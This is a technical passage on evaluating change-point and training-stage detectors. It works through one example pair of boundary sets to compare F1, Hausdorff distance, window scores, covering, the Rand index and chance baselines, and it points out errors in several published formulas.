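Reporting both directed distances helps show whether a detector missed changes or added false ones. *Change Point Detection for Cell Populations Measured via Flow Cytometry* (Kei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports both for 50 simulated series of 296 time points, each with changes at 100 and 200. For the paper's own detector, the distance from the true changes to the detected ones averaged 2.98 time points, and the distance from the detected changes to the true ones averaged 39.72. The detector nearly always found both changes, but it sometimes added a false one far from either.

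An older detector in the same comparison, E-Divisive, averaged 12.10 and 18.32. The larger of two distances can't exceed their sum, so E-Divisive's average Hausdorff distance is at most 30.42. The new detector's is at least 39.72, so E-Divisive would rank first by Hausdorff distance, even though it missed an average of 0.92 of the two changes in each series, compared with 0.04 for the new detector. It also returned more false changes, 1.20 per series compared with 0.60. E-Divisive would rank first only because its worst detection was, on average, closer to a true change.

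Another remedy is to replace the maximum with the mean or median nearest distance. The mean uses every boundary, so one stray has less influence, but adding a near-duplicate boundary can improve it. If B gained a boundary at 22, next to its boundary at 23, the mean from A to B would fall from 3.33 to 3 and the mean from B to A from 5 to 4.2. The median doesn't depend on how large the worst distances are, so B's last boundary could move from 91 to 99 without changing the median of 4. With three or four boundaries per set, printing all the nearest distances is easiest, and summaries become necessary only when a study covers many runs.

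An empty boundary set has no nearest boundary, so all these distances are undefined when exactly one detector returns nothing. Adding a trivial boundary at checkpoint 1 to every set, as van den Burg and Williams do, would make them defined, but they would then oddly depend on how late the other set's boundary is. An empty set would be 9 checkpoints from a set with one boundary at 10, and 89 from a set with one boundary at 90. Leaving such runs out of the average is no better unless the study also reports how many there were, because in them one detector found a change and the other found none.

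The choice of unit also affects the Hausdorff distance and can change which pair of boundaries determines it. Suppose one detector divides a Pythia run at steps 16 and 100,000, and another divides it at steps 256 and 103,000. The early boundaries are four checkpoints apart and the late ones three, so the distance is 4 checkpoints, determined by the early pair. In steps, the gaps are 240 and 3,000, so the distance is 3,000, determined by the late pair. On a logarithmic scale, the early pair determines the distance again, because 256 is sixteen times 16, while 103,000 is only 3% more than 100,000.

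### Signed offsets

All the distances so far ignore which set's boundary comes later. Subtracting A's position from B's for each matched pair gives a signed offset, which is positive when B is later. In the worked example, the offsets at M = 6 are +2, +6 and −2, with a mean of +2. At M = 5 only +2 and −2 remain, and the mean is 0. There is no sign of a constant delay. For the sets {10, 14} and {13, 17}, by contrast, both offsets are +3, as a constant delay would produce.

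A consistent offset often comes from how the detectors work. One may smooth its curve with an average of past checkpoints, or the two may number boundaries differently. It can also be a real effect that the researcher is looking for, such as an internal structure that always forms shortly before the behaviour that depends on it. The offsets alone aren't enough to distinguish these cases. Running both detectors on the same curve can help, because any offset that remains must come from the detectors.

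One run rarely has enough boundaries to show that one detector consistently lags the other. If each offset is equally likely to be positive or negative, three offsets will share a sign a quarter of the time. Offsets from several runs are more informative, provided the tolerance is wide enough to cover the delay. With a tolerance of M = 5, a constant delay of eight checkpoints between well-separated boundaries produces no matches, so there are no offsets to average.

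Chavelli and colleagues also treat small shifts as a separate kind of error in TSB-SEG's State Matching Score, which is for labelled segments. A slightly early or late boundary has a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a segment that the detector misses entirely. Early and late shifts fall into the same category, however, so this score can't reveal a systematic delay either.

### Gaussian F1

Gaussian F1, which the same benchmark introduces, keeps the form of F1 but replaces the yes-or-no match with a reward that falls smoothly with distance. For two boundaries d checkpoints apart, the reward is

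G = exp( −d² / (2σ²) )

where σ is a width that the researcher chooses. The reward is 1 for an exact match, 0.61 at a distance of σ, 0.14 at 2σ and 0.01 at 3σ. Each boundary can still belong to only one pair. If W is the sum of the rewards, soft precision is W / |B|, soft recall is W / |A|, and their harmonic mean is

Gaussian F1 = 2W / (|A| + |B|)

In the worked pair with σ = 5, the two gaps of two checkpoints score 0.923 each and the gap of six scores 0.487. These add up to W = 2.333, so Gaussian F1 is 4.666/7 = 0.667, which lies between the ordinary F1 of 0.571 at M = 5 and 0.857 at M = 6. Gaussian F1 also changes gradually as a boundary moves. Moving B's boundary from 57 to 56 would raise Gaussian F1 from 0.667 to 0.701, but would raise ordinary F1 at M = 5 from 0.571 to 0.857.

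Partial credit also mostly removes an oddity of ordinary F1, which at M = 5 rises if detector B leaves out its boundary at 57. Gaussian F1 instead falls to 0.615 without that boundary. An additional boundary raises Gaussian F1 if its reward is more than half the score without it, so here a boundary helps B only if it is within seven checkpoints of 51.

The choice of width σ still needs a justification. TSB-SEG defaults to 1% of the series length, which suits series of thousands of samples. On a run of 100 checkpoints, that default gives σ = 1 and a score of 0.077 for the worked pair, while widths of 2 and 10 give 0.350 and 0.799. As with the tolerance, it is better to base the width on the scatter of the detectors' own boundaries than on the length of the run.

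As with ordinary F1, the score can depend on how the boundaries are matched. Chavelli and colleagues describe their matching procedure as greedy. For {10, 14} and {13, 17} with σ = 3, taking the best pair first gives a score of 0.506, while the matching with the largest total reward gives 0.607. A program can search for that matching directly, which takes no noticeable time for sets of this size.

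### Window scores from text segmentation

Researchers who divide texts into topics have long needed a score that gives partial credit, because human annotators often agree that a topic changes but not on the exact sentence. The score they use most is Pk, an error measure that Beeferman, Berger and Lafferty introduced in the late 1990s, where 0 is perfect. Pevzner and Hearst (2002) describe the procedure in *A Critique and Improvement of an Evaluation Metric for Text Segmentation*. Two positions k units apart are moved along the whole text, where k is half the average segment length in the reference. Pk is the share of placements at which the two segmentations differ on whether both positions are in the same segment.

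With B as the reference in the worked pair, the average segment has 20 checkpoints, so k = 10 and there are 90 placements. The boundaries 21 and 23 cause four disagreements, 51 and 57 cause twelve, 81 and 79 cause four, and 91 causes ten, so Pk is 30/90 = 0.333. In general, a boundary that is off by e positions adds 2e disagreements, and a boundary missing from one side adds up to k. An offset greater than k/2 therefore adds more disagreements than leaving the boundary out. Here, the offset of six adds twelve, whereas leaving that boundary out would add ten.

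Pevzner and Hearst found several faults in Pk:

- It penalises missed boundaries about twice as much as false ones. In their simulation with 1,000 segments of 20 to 30 units, removing each boundary with probability one half gave an error of 0.245, while adding a false boundary to each segment with the same probability gave 0.128.
- It checks only whether there is a boundary between the two positions, not how many there are, so it can overlook errors in short segments.
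- An extra boundary at distance e from a correct one costs e placements, while a single boundary misplaced by e costs 2e. A detector can thus do better by returning both the right boundary and a wrong one next to it than by returning one boundary slightly out of place.

Their replacement, WindowDiff, counts each segmentation's boundaries between the two positions and records an error whenever the counts differ. In the same simulation it gave 0.245 for missed boundaries and 0.240 for false ones. A near miss still adds 2e errors, but an isolated false boundary now adds about k, however close it is to a true one. For the worked pair at k = 10, WindowDiff is also 0.333, because no window contains two boundaries from the same set.

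Fournier (2013), in *Evaluating Text Segmentation using Boundary Edit Distance*, lists faults that remain in both scores. One is that the scores are asymmetric, because k comes from the reference. With A as the reference in the worked pair, half the average segment is 12.5 checkpoints, and neither definition includes a rounding rule. Rounding down to 12 gives an error of 26/88 = 0.295 instead of 0.333. When comparing detectors, a researcher can easily remove the asymmetry by fixing k beforehand, so that swapping the sets does not change the score.

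Window scores also give less weight to errors near the beginning and end of a sequence, because fewer windows cover those positions. This fault is more of a problem for training runs. In a Pythia run, the first 11 checkpoints cover the first 512 steps, so a window score would give little weight to disagreements about this early phase. Padding both ends with k extra positions corrects this. WindowDiff can also saturate. In a test by Fournier and Inkpen with 100 units and k = 25, it reached its maximum error after seven extra boundaries, so further false boundaries didn't change the score.

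Pk is still common despite these problems. In *Recent Trends in Linear Text Segmentation*, Ghinassi, Newell and colleagues (2024) looked at a sample of works published after 2020 and counted 15 that used Pk, 11 that used F1 and 5 that used WindowDiff.

### Counting edits

Fournier and Inkpen's segmentation similarity, S, counts the edits needed to turn one segmentation into the other, without using windows. Adding or removing a boundary is one edit, and so is moving a boundary to an adjacent position, although removing it and adding it again would take two. S is 1 minus the ratio of edits to possible boundary positions. It is symmetric, and by default only boundaries in adjacent positions count as near misses.

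The worked pair has 99 possible places and no boundaries in adjacent positions, so turning A into B takes seven edits (three removals and four additions). S is therefore 1 − 7/99 = 0.929, which looks like excellent agreement even though the two sets share no boundary. A detector that finds nothing would score higher against A than B does, at 0.970, because an empty set needs only three edits to become A. Widening the definition of a near miss to moves of up to six positions, with the authors' sliding cost, raises S for the worked pair only to 0.940.

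S is high because it counts as agreement the many places where neither detector puts a boundary. Fournier calls such values "cosmetically high", and they also raise the chance-corrected coefficients that he and Inkpen built on S. His replacement, boundary similarity, divides by the number of matched and unmatched boundaries, so the empty places don't affect the score. He compares the scores on an 11-line passage of Coleridge's *Kubla Khan* with two reference boundaries. Missing one boundary, misplacing one by a line, and adding a false one all give an S of 0.9, and WindowDiff is also the same for all three. Boundary similarity gives 0.5, 0.75 and 0.667, respectively.

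That ordering is sensible, but partial credit helps only with near misses. *When F1 Fails* (2025), a paper on dividing dialogue into topics, points out that boundary scores can still mislead when one side divides the material more finely than the other. B's boundary at 91 is a small example. Boundary similarity also needs a limit on how far apart two boundaries can be and still count as a near miss. With the default limit of one position, the worked pair scores 0, so a researcher who wants to give partial credit to boundaries two checkpoints apart must again choose how wide a gap to accept.

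## Covering and other scores of segment overlap

Covering compares the stages themselves instead of the boundaries between them, so it needs neither a tolerance nor a width. It builds on intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index, which is the number of checkpoints in both of two segments divided by the number in at least one. IoU ranges from 0 for segments with no checkpoints in common to 1 for identical segments. For example, A's stage 21–50 and B's stage 23–56 share 28 checkpoints and together contain 36, so their IoU is 28/36 ≈ 0.778.

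To compute the covering of A by B, take each segment of A, find its highest IoU with any segment of B, and average these values, giving each segment of A a weight proportional to its length. For a run of T checkpoints:

C(A, B) = (1/T) × sum over segments s of A of |s| × ( max over segments t of B of IoU(s, t) )

The formula comes from image segmentation, the task of dividing a picture into regions. Van den Burg and Williams take it from a 2010 paper by Arbelaez and others, and note that the two problems are similar. The contours and regions of an image correspond to the boundaries and segments of a training run, and one description can be converted into the other. For instance, *From Contours to Regions*, by Arbelaez, Maire and colleagues, presents an algorithm that builds regions from the output of any contour detector.

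One reason for scoring regions in images doesn't apply to training runs. *Machine learning of hierarchical clustering to segment 2D and 3D images* (2013) objects to boundary precision and recall because a small change in the detected boundaries can greatly change the segmentation. For example, a one-pixel gap in a long contour can merge two regions while nearly all of the contour still matches. A boundary in a training run is a single cut, so it can't have a gap. The reason to use covering must instead be that the researcher cares about the stages themselves.

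### Covering on the worked pair

| Stage | Best match in the other segmentation | IoU | Length × IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1–20 | 1–22 | 20/22 = 0.909 | 18.2 |
| A: 21–50 | 23–56 | 28/36 = 0.778 | 23.3 |
| A: 51–80 | 57–78 | 22/30 = 0.733 | 22.0 |
| A: 81–100 | 91–100 | 10/20 = 0.500 | 10.0 |
| B: 1–22 | 1–20 | 20/22 = 0.909 | 20.0 |
| B: 23–56 | 21–50 | 28/36 = 0.778 | 26.4 |
| B: 57–78 | 51–80 | 22/30 = 0.733 | 16.1 |
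| B: 79–90 | 81–100 | 10/22 = 0.455 | 5.5 |
| B: 91–100 | 81–100 | 10/20 = 0.500 | 5.0 |

A's four rows add up to 73.5, so the covering of A by B is 0.735. B's five rows add up to 73.0, so the covering of B by A is 0.730. For comparison, when van den Burg and Williams scored each of their human annotators against the others, the median covering was about 0.8.

Covering doesn't require deciding whether 51 and 57 are the same boundary, because the gap of six checkpoints lowers the overlap of the stages on either side. It also avoids a problem with F1 at M = 5, which rises if B leaves out its boundary at 57. Without that boundary, B would have one stage from 23 to 78, and the covering of A by B would fall from 0.735 to 0.571. Leaving out the boundary at 91 instead would raise the covering to 0.817, because A's last stage would no longer be split in two.

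### Two directions and the penalty for extra boundaries

The two directions give almost equal scores for this pair, but they can differ more. Published work uses both. Van den Burg and Williams match each annotated segment to the best detected one, while *Image Segmentation Using Hierarchical Merge Tree* (2015) matches each proposed segment to the best true one. A report of a covering score should therefore state the direction.

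In TSB-SEG, Chavelli and colleagues criticise the first direction as largely insensitive to over-segmentation, meaning extra boundaries that cut true segments into pieces. The criticism is partly right. Suppose a detector finds all of A's boundaries and adds one at 66, which cuts the stage 51–80 into two pieces of 15. That stage now has an IoU of 0.5, and the covering of A falls to 0.85. Adding more boundaries at 69, 72, 75 and 78 leaves the covering at 0.85, because the formula uses only the best match, which is still 51–65.

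The small pieces do affect the score in the opposite direction. With the single extra boundary it is also 0.85, since each half has an IoU of 0.5 with the whole stage. With all five it is 0.79. In general, if a stage is cut into pieces whose shares of its length are p₁, p₂ and so on, the stage's score is the largest share in the first direction and p₁² + p₂² + … in the second. The two are equal when all the pieces have the same length.

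Bidirectional covering, which Chavelli and colleagues use as their main boundary score, is the harmonic mean of the two directions:

BiC = 2 × C(A, B) × C(B, A) / ( C(A, B) + C(B, A) )

Bidirectional covering is 0.733 for the worked pair. It penalizes over-segmentation rather mildly, falling from 0.85 with one extra boundary to 0.819 with the five extra boundaries. Even a detector that adds a boundary at every checkpoint from 66 to 80 has a bidirectional covering of 0.813 with A, while its F1 is 0.286. The covering stays high because the added boundaries all fall within half of one stage.

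Covering in the standard direction, which Chavelli and colleagues call insensitive, still falls when a detector over-segments the whole series. In the benchmark of van den Burg and Williams, a kernel-based detector called KCPA had an average covering of only 0.069 in this direction at its default settings, almost certainly because it cut the series into many tiny pieces. The score does not change when a detector makes further cuts outside the largest piece of each stage.

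### Why long stages dominate

Covering weights each stage by its length, so a poor match on a short stage lowers the score very little. This matters for training runs, where the early stages are often short. If one detector places boundaries at 6 and 11, giving stages of 5, 5 and 90 checkpoints, and a second places them at 9 and 11, they disagree on most of the second stage, whose best IoU is 0.4. The covering of the first segmentation by the second is still 0.951. If the first detector instead finds two stages of 50 checkpoints, with a boundary at 51, and the second places that boundary at 54, the disagreement is again three checkpoints. Both stages now overlap almost completely, but covering is slightly lower, at 0.942.

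This happens because a short stage loses a large share of its overlap but has little weight in the average. The two effects nearly cancel, so a boundary misplaced by e checkpoints lowers covering by at most about 2e/T, however short the neighboring stages are. Under the partition view, a given shift is more serious between short stages, as it should be, but the weighted average removes most of that difference.

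An unweighted average of the best overlaps would keep it. For the short early stages above, this average is (0.625 + 0.4 + 1)/3 = 0.675 instead of 0.951. In their 2025 critique of segmentation scores, Chavelli and colleagues describe covering in words as an average over the number of segments, but their formula has the usual weights. Code written from the description alone would give different values.

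The researcher can also change how stage length is measured. In a full Pythia run, the first 11 of 154 checkpoints cover the first 512 steps, so stages within this period have a combined weight of 7% if length is counted in checkpoints. Their weight falls to 0.4% if length is counted in training steps, and rises to 53% on a logarithmic scale of steps. If a study of early training measures length in steps, the early stages therefore have almost no effect on its covering score.

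### The score of a detector that finds nothing

An empty boundary set implies one segment that covers the whole run. A stage of length |s| lies entirely inside it, so their IoU is |s|/T. The stage also has a weight of |s|/T, and the covering is the sum of the squared shares:

C(A, empty) = sum over segments s of A of ( |s| / T )²

For A this is 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.26. In the other direction, the best match for the single segment is A's longest stage, which gives 0.30, and bidirectional covering is 0.279. So a detector that finds none of A's boundaries still scores about a quarter of the maximum.

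The sum is smallest when all the stages have the same length, when it equals one divided by the number of stages. It can be much larger when one stage takes up most of the run. If a detector places a single boundary at step 256 of a full Pythia run, 9 checkpoints fall before it and 145 from it onward. The covering by an empty set is then 0.890, well above the 0.735 of the worked pair, even though B has a boundary near each of A's in that pair.

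In van den Burg and Williams's benchmark, a baseline called ZERO, which always reports no change, has an average covering of 0.566 on the series with a single variable. That is higher than seven of the thirteen real detectors at their default settings. The best detector, binary segmentation, reaches 0.672, and no detector is significantly better than ZERO in that experiment. The covering formula isn't the only cause of ZERO's relatively high score, because some annotators marked no changes and ZERO gets a perfect score against them.

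The 2025 critique also reports that an algorithm called TICC has an average covering of 0.67 on 32 series with two or three segments each, but an average adjusted Rand index, which is corrected for chance, of 0.16. On at least one of these series, TICC returns a single segment, meaning it detects no boundaries. A covering score for training stages is hard to interpret without the score for an empty set of boundaries.

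### The Rand index

The Rand index also compares partitions, but it is based on pairs of checkpoints. Two segmentations agree on a pair if both put the two checkpoints in the same segment or both put them in different segments. The index is the share of all pairs on which they agree.

A run of 100 checkpoints has 100 × 99/2 = 4,950 pairs. In the worked example, A and B both keep 906 pairs together and both separate 3,472. The Rand index is therefore 4,378/4,950 = 0.884.

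*A more efficient algorithm to compute the Rand Index for change-point problems* (Prates, 2021) counts the disagreements directly from the ends of the segments. For example, checkpoint 30 is in a stage that ends at 50 in A and at 56 in B. Among later checkpoints, A and B disagree only about 51 to 56, which B puts in the same stage as 30 and A doesn't. The number of disagreements for a checkpoint is thus the distance between the two ends, here 6. Adding these distances over all checkpoints gives 572, and 1 − 572/4,950 is again 0.884. The algorithm skips from segment to segment, so its running time depends on the number of boundaries, not the length of the run.

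The Rand index uses only a small part of its scale, so a value of 0.884 does not show better agreement than a covering of 0.733. Most pairs of checkpoints are far apart, and almost any segmentation with several stages separates them. A detector that places its boundaries at 11, 36, 66 and 91, halfway through each of A's stages, has a Rand index of 0.763 with A and a bidirectional covering of 0.405. A detector that marks a boundary at every checkpoint would have a Rand index of 0.747. Van den Burg and Williams chose covering over the Rand index partly because of this narrow range. *Machine learning of hierarchical clustering to segment 2D and 3D images* adds that the useful range differs between datasets, which makes averages over datasets hard to interpret. The adjusted Rand index addresses this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, so its value depends on the null model used to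 calculate that agreement.

Long stages dominate the Rand index even more than they dominate covering, because the number of pairs in a stage grows with the square of its length. In the earlier example, where the two sets disagree on whether a boundary is at 6 or 9, the Rand index is 0.996. The same three-checkpoint shift between two stages of 50 checkpoints each lowers it to 0.941.

Image researchers often replace the Rand index with the variation of information. It measures how uncertain a checkpoint's stage in one segmentation remains once its stage in the other is known, summed over both directions. Identical segmentations score 0. In the worked pair, knowing the stage in A leaves 0.62 bits of uncertainty about the stage in B, and knowing the stage in B leaves 0.40 bits about A, for a total of 1.03. The first figure is larger because B has the finer division, so the two parts are worth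 reporting separately, although few readers will have a sense of how much disagreement 0.62 bits is.

### Errors in the printed formulas

Several published versions of the Rand index contain mistakes. Truong and colleagues count each pair of checkpoints once but divide by T(T − 1), which is twice the number of pairs. Their printed formula therefore gives 0.442 for the worked pair of segmentations and 0.5 for two identical ones, although they state that total agreement scores 1.

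The documentation of their software has given two other versions of the formula. An older page, ruptures' *Rand index*, correctly divides by T(T − 1)/2. The newer page, ruptures' *Rand index (randindex)*, divides by T(T + 1)/2. This divisor includes each checkpoint paired with itself, but the numerator doesn't, so identical segmentations of 100 checkpoints would score 0.980 instead of 1. According to the newer page, the function uses Prates's algorithm, which has the correct divisor, so the mistake probably affects only the documentation.

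The 2025 critique by Chavelli and colleagues describes the index correctly in words, but its formula leaves out the pairs that both segmentations separate, so the formula would give 0.183 for the worked pair. This does not affect their experiments, because they computed the adjusted index with a standard software library. Anyone who writes their own version can catch all these mistakes by scoring a boundary set against itself and checking that the result is 1.

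### The 2025 critique and scores for states

Chavelli and colleagues argue that the usual scores can't distinguish errors that matter from errors that don't. They support this with three drawings, one each for F1, covering and the adjusted Rand index. Each shows two segmentations of the same series that get the same score, though one is clearly closer to the truth. The two detectors above are another such case for covering, since one adds a single boundary to A and the other adds five, but both cover A at 0.85.

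Their example for the adjusted Rand index compares a late boundary with an isolated error in the middle of a segment. The two get equal scores only if labels can recur. Suppose the true states are walking for checkpoints 1–50 and running for 51–100. One detector switches to running six checkpoints late. Another switches on time but labels checkpoints 73–78 as walking. Both label six running checkpoints as walking, so all the counts in the formula are the same. The plain Rand index is 0.886 for both, and their adjusted scores are also equal.

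If the second result is only a boundary set, {51, 73, 79}, it does not show that 73–78 resembles the beginning. Both 73–78 and the stretch after it then count as new segments, and the Rand index is 0.849. The criticism is therefore weaker for boundary sets than for labelled states.

The critique divides errors into four types. An error here is an unbroken stretch of checkpoints with one wrong label.

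- **Delay:** the stretch lies within one true state and adjoins a correctly labelled part of the neighbouring state, so a boundary is merely early or late.
- **Isolation:** the stretch lies in the middle of one true state.
- **Transition:** the stretch contains parts of two true states.
- **Missing:** the stretch contains parts of three or more.

The weighted adjusted Rand index is one of two new scores that use these ideas. It gives each checkpoint a weight of 1 + 0.1d, where d is the checkpoint's distance from the nearest true boundary. In the walking example, the six checkpoints affected by the late switch have a total weight of about 8, and the six in the isolated error have about 21, so the score now penalizes the isolated error more. The score is asymmetric because its weights come from the true boundaries.

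The State Matching Score first pairs the labels of the two segmentations so that as many checkpoints as possible agree. It then subtracts a penalty for each error based on the error's length and type. Isolation errors have the highest weight, 0.8. If all the weights are zero, the score is the share of checkpoints with the right label. Chavelli and colleagues drew the weights at random 100 times and found that the score had an average standard deviation of about 0.03, so the exact weights matter little. They acknowledge that the score can overvalue a prediction with a single segment because it doesn't correct for chance.

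With A as the reference, 80 of the worked pair's 100 checkpoints have the right label, but the type of one error depends on how the program breaks a tie. B's stages 79–90 and 91–100 each share ten checkpoints with A's last stage, and only one of them can be its partner. If the program chooses 91–100, then 79–90 is a transition error, because it crosses A's boundary at 81. If it chooses 79–90, then 91–100 fits none of the four definitions, because no part of A's last stage follows it. Extra boundaries near the end of a run are common enough that anyone using these error types should decide in advance how to treat them.

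State scores are useful when a state can return. In TSB-SEG, Chavelli and colleagues compared bidirectional covering with the State Matching Score on the same results. The two scores were within 0.05 of each other in 41% of runs without recurring states, but in only 23% of runs with them. On recordings of hydraulic pumps, which repeat the same operating modes many times, the State Matching Score was typically 0.18 lower than covering because detectors found the correct boundaries but gave the segments the wrong labels.

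In most training studies each stage occurs once, so the labels "first stage", "second stage" and so on add no information beyond the boundaries. Labels matter for methods in which states can recur, such as Hu and colleagues' hidden Markov model. But a curve's return to an earlier value doesn't by itself show that a stage has returned. For example, Kakati's encoders lost much of their ability to represent the known factors, but this doesn't mean the networks went back to how they were before they gained it. A researcher who uses a state score needs separate grounds for treating two periods of training as the same stage.

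### The worked pair under every score

The table gives each score for B against A, and then for an empty boundary set against A. Pk and WindowDiff measure error, so lower is better. At k = 10, B does no better on either than a detector that found nothing, because missing all three boundaries also makes thirty windows wrong in total.

| Score | B and A | Empty set and A | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
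| F1, M = 5 | 0.571 | 0 | How far apart matched boundaries are, and how wide a miss is |
| F1, M = 6 | 0.857 | 0 | The same, with 51 and 57 now a match |
| Hausdorff distance | 10 | undefined | Every boundary except the worst one |
| Mean nearest distance, from A / from B | 3.33 / 5 | undefined | Redundant boundaries close to a correct one |
| Gaussian F1, σ = 5 | 0.667 | 0 | Differences between misses much wider than σ |
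| Pk, k = 10 | 0.333 | 0.333 | How many boundaries a window contains |
| WindowDiff, k = 10 | 0.333 | 0.333 | Much of the disagreement near the ends of the run |
| Segmentation similarity | 0.929 | 0.970 | Most differences, when boundaries are rare |
| Boundary similarity, default | 0 | 0 | Near misses of more than one checkpoint |
| Covering of A | 0.735 | 0.26 | Extra cuts outside the largest piece of a stage |
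| Covering of the other set | 0.730 | 0.30 | A's extra cuts, in the same way |
| Bidirectional covering | 0.733 | 0.279 | Most errors between short stages, and which set is finer |
| Rand index | 0.884 | 0.253 | Nearly all errors between short stages |
| Variation of information, in bits | 1.03 | 1.97 | Where in the run the disagreement lies |
| State matching without weights | 0.80 | 0.30 | Whether an error is a delay or a misplaced stage |

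## How often randomly placed boundaries fall within tolerance

If detector B had placed its four boundaries at random, some would probably still have landed near A's. An F1 of 0.571 at M = 5 is therefore evidence that the two detectors respond to the same changes only if random boundaries rarely score that high.

### The chance that one boundary matches

A random boundary can fall on any checkpoint from 2 to 100, because checkpoint 1 always starts the first segment. That leaves N = 99 positions, and the simplest assumption is that they are all equally likely. At M = 5, A's boundary at 21 matches anything from 16 to 26: the position itself and five on either side, or 2M + 1 = 11 positions. A's three windows are 16–26, 46–56 and 76–86. They don't overlap, so together they contain 33 positions, and the chance of a match is 33/99, or one in three. For K well-separated boundaries:

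chance of a match = K(2M + 1) / N

The formula needs two corrections when the windows are wide. If two neighbouring boundaries are g checkpoints apart and g is less than 2M + 1, their windows share 2M + 1 − g positions, which should count only once. Positions before the start or after the end of the run should not count at all. For example, B's four windows at M = 10 contain 84 positions before correction. The windows around 79 and 91 share nine positions, and the last window reaches checkpoint 101, one past the end. Subtracting these ten leaves 74 positions, so a random boundary has a 75% chance of matching a boundary in B.

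The same count can show how surprising each of B's boundaries is without a fixed tolerance, if M is replaced with the distance from that boundary to its nearest neighbour in A. B's boundaries at 23 and 79 are each two checkpoints from one of A's, and a random boundary comes at least that close with probability 15/99 = 0.15. The probability is 39/99 = 0.39 for the boundary at 57 and 63/99 = 0.64 for the one at 91. The six-checkpoint gap between 51 and 57 is therefore unremarkable on its own.

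A similar problem arises with gravitational-wave detectors, where thousands of auxiliary sensors record disturbances and some of these occur close to a possible signal by chance. Essick, Mo and Katsavounidis (2020), in *A Coincidence Null-Test for Poisson-Distributed Events*, derive the chance that the nearest disturbance is within a time τ of a given moment. If disturbances occur independently at a constant average rate λ, this chance is 1 − exp(−2λτ). With A's rate of 3/99 and τ = 6, the formula gives 0.305 instead of 0.394. It is lower partly because the formula treats time as continuous, so each window has length 12 instead of covering 13 positions. The formula also allows A's boundaries to fall close together, where their windows overlap and cover less of the run.

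### The chance of matching as well as B does

B has two matches at M = 5. If each of four random boundaries has a one-in-three chance of landing in a window, the number that do so follows a binomial distribution. The chance of two or more is

1 − (2/3)⁴ − 4 × (1/3) × (2/3)³ = 0.41

This is too high, because two random boundaries near 21 would both count, although one-to-one matching allows only one of them. The number of matches is really the number of A's windows that contain at least one random boundary. Each window has a probability of 1/9, which gives:

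- **No window:** all four boundaries miss, with probability (6/9)⁴ = 0.198.
- **Exactly one window:** for a particular window, all four boundaries fall either inside it or outside all three, but not all outside. This has probability (7/9)⁴ − (6/9)⁴ = 0.168, or 0.505 for the three windows together.
- **Two or three windows:** the remainder, 0.297.

A detector that ignored the data would therefore do at least as well as B about 30% of the time. At M = 6, where B matches all three of A's boundaries, the chance is 0.044. The binomial calculation gives 0.17, so double counting matters even more here. The 30% and 0.044 figures include cases where two random boundaries fall on the same checkpoint. Excluding those cases changes the figures only slightly, to 0.304 and 0.046.

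The rule that generates the random boundaries is the null model, and their average score is the chance baseline. Both the baseline and the chance of doing as well as B depend strongly on the tolerance:

| M | F1 of B and A | Average F1 of four random boundaries and A | Chance of at least as many matches as B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.571 | 0.160 | 0.077 |
| 5 | 0.571 | 0.322 | 0.297 |
| 6 | 0.857 | 0.369 | 0.044 |
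| 10 | 0.857 | 0.527 | 0.156 |
| 14 | 0.857 | 0.643 | 0.338 |

The F1 of 0.571 is much better evidence at M = 2 than at M = 5, and the F1 of 0.857 is fairly surprising at M = 6 but unremarkable at M = 14. The chance that randomly placed boundaries would match this well is lowest at M = 6, at 0.044, because the third match first appears there. A researcher who chose M = 6 for that reason can't take the 0.044 at face value.

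Scharwächter and Müller (2020), in *Statistical Evaluation of Anomaly Detectors for Sequences*, found the same effect of tolerance in real data. They tested whether jumps in the number of German tweets containing the word "earthquake" coincided with severe earthquakes around the world, then repeated the test with the earthquake dates shuffled. Precision and recall rose with the tolerance for both the real and the shuffled dates, but tended to rise faster for the shuffled ones. With a tolerance of two days, one setting of the detector had a modest precision of 0.56 and recall of 0.49, but none of 10,000 shuffles reached either score.

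The chance also depends slightly on which set is random. If B stays fixed and A's three boundaries are placed at random, B's windows at M = 5 contain 44 of the 99 positions, and the chance of two or more matches is 0.329 instead of 0.297. A test based on F1 can be asymmetric even though F1 is symmetric, so a study should state which set it randomised.

### Event coincidence analysis

Climate researchers already use a version of this calculation. Donges, Schleussner and colleagues (2016), in *Event coincidence analysis for quantifying statistical interrelationships between event time series*, test whether events of one kind, such as floods, tend to precede events of another, such as epidemics. They calculate the share of epidemics that have at least one flood in the preceding ΔT months, then compare it with the share expected if the events were independent and scattered uniformly at random.

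If a record of length T contains N floods, the chance that at least one of them falls in the window before a given epidemic is

1 − (1 − ΔT/T)^N

The number of epidemics with a flood in their window then follows a binomial distribution, with one trial for each epidemic. The original window extends in only one direction. *CoinCalc*, a software package for this analysis (Siegmund, Siegmund and Donner, 2016), also allows a symmetric window. For data in discrete time steps, the symmetric window's width is 2ΔT + 1, the same as the 2M + 1 above.

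A higher rate of coincidence can be weaker evidence than a lower one. In the flood data, about 20% of epidemics followed a flood within a month, significantly more than expected by chance. The share rose with longer windows, but beyond three months it no longer differed clearly from chance, except at nine to thirteen months. Donges and colleagues warn that this later result could come from successive rainy seasons, which bring both floods and disease.

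For the worked pair at M = 5, the chance that at least one of B's four boundaries falls near a given boundary of A is 1 − (8/9)⁴ = 0.376. The binomial formula with three trials then gives a 0.317 chance of two or more matches, close to the exact 0.297. At M = 6, it gives a 0.080 chance of three matches, nearly twice the exact 0.044. The formula treats A's three boundaries as independent trials, but a random boundary that lands near 21 can't also land near 51. Because B has only four boundaries, each one that matches a boundary of A makes the other matches noticeably less likely.

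For the binomial test, Donges and colleagues require many events in both series and windows much shorter than the typical gap between events. When they simulated series that broke these conditions, the formula tended to overestimate both the expected share of coincidences and its spread. One reason must be that the formula ignores how the ends of the record cut windows short. *Does Terrorism Trigger Online Hate Speech?* (Scharwächter and Müller, 2020) uses discrete time and requires events to be further apart than the tolerance, so that its one-sided windows don't overlap. For symmetric windows, the gap must exceed 2M. B's boundaries at 79 and 91 meet this condition at M = 5 but not at M = 6.

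Training runs typically have three or four boundaries, so they rarely meet the first condition. CoinCalc's alternative is to draw many random sets with the same number of events and count how often they score at least as well as the real set. This takes a few lines of code for boundary sets, and it also works for overlapping windows and for scores such as covering. The direct count above is enough when the windows are separate.

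Simulation still assumes that boundaries fall independently of one another. In the earthquake study, Scharwächter and Müller found that the number of correct alarms varied more across shuffles than the binomial distribution allows, probably because alarms cluster, so a single shuffled earthquake near a cluster makes several alarms correct at once. Stage detectors often space their boundaries apart instead, because they use a minimum segment length. Such a detector can't place two boundaries in the same narrow window, so on average it should match more of A's boundaries by chance than four independent draws would. Tests that preserve the spacing of boundaries account for this.

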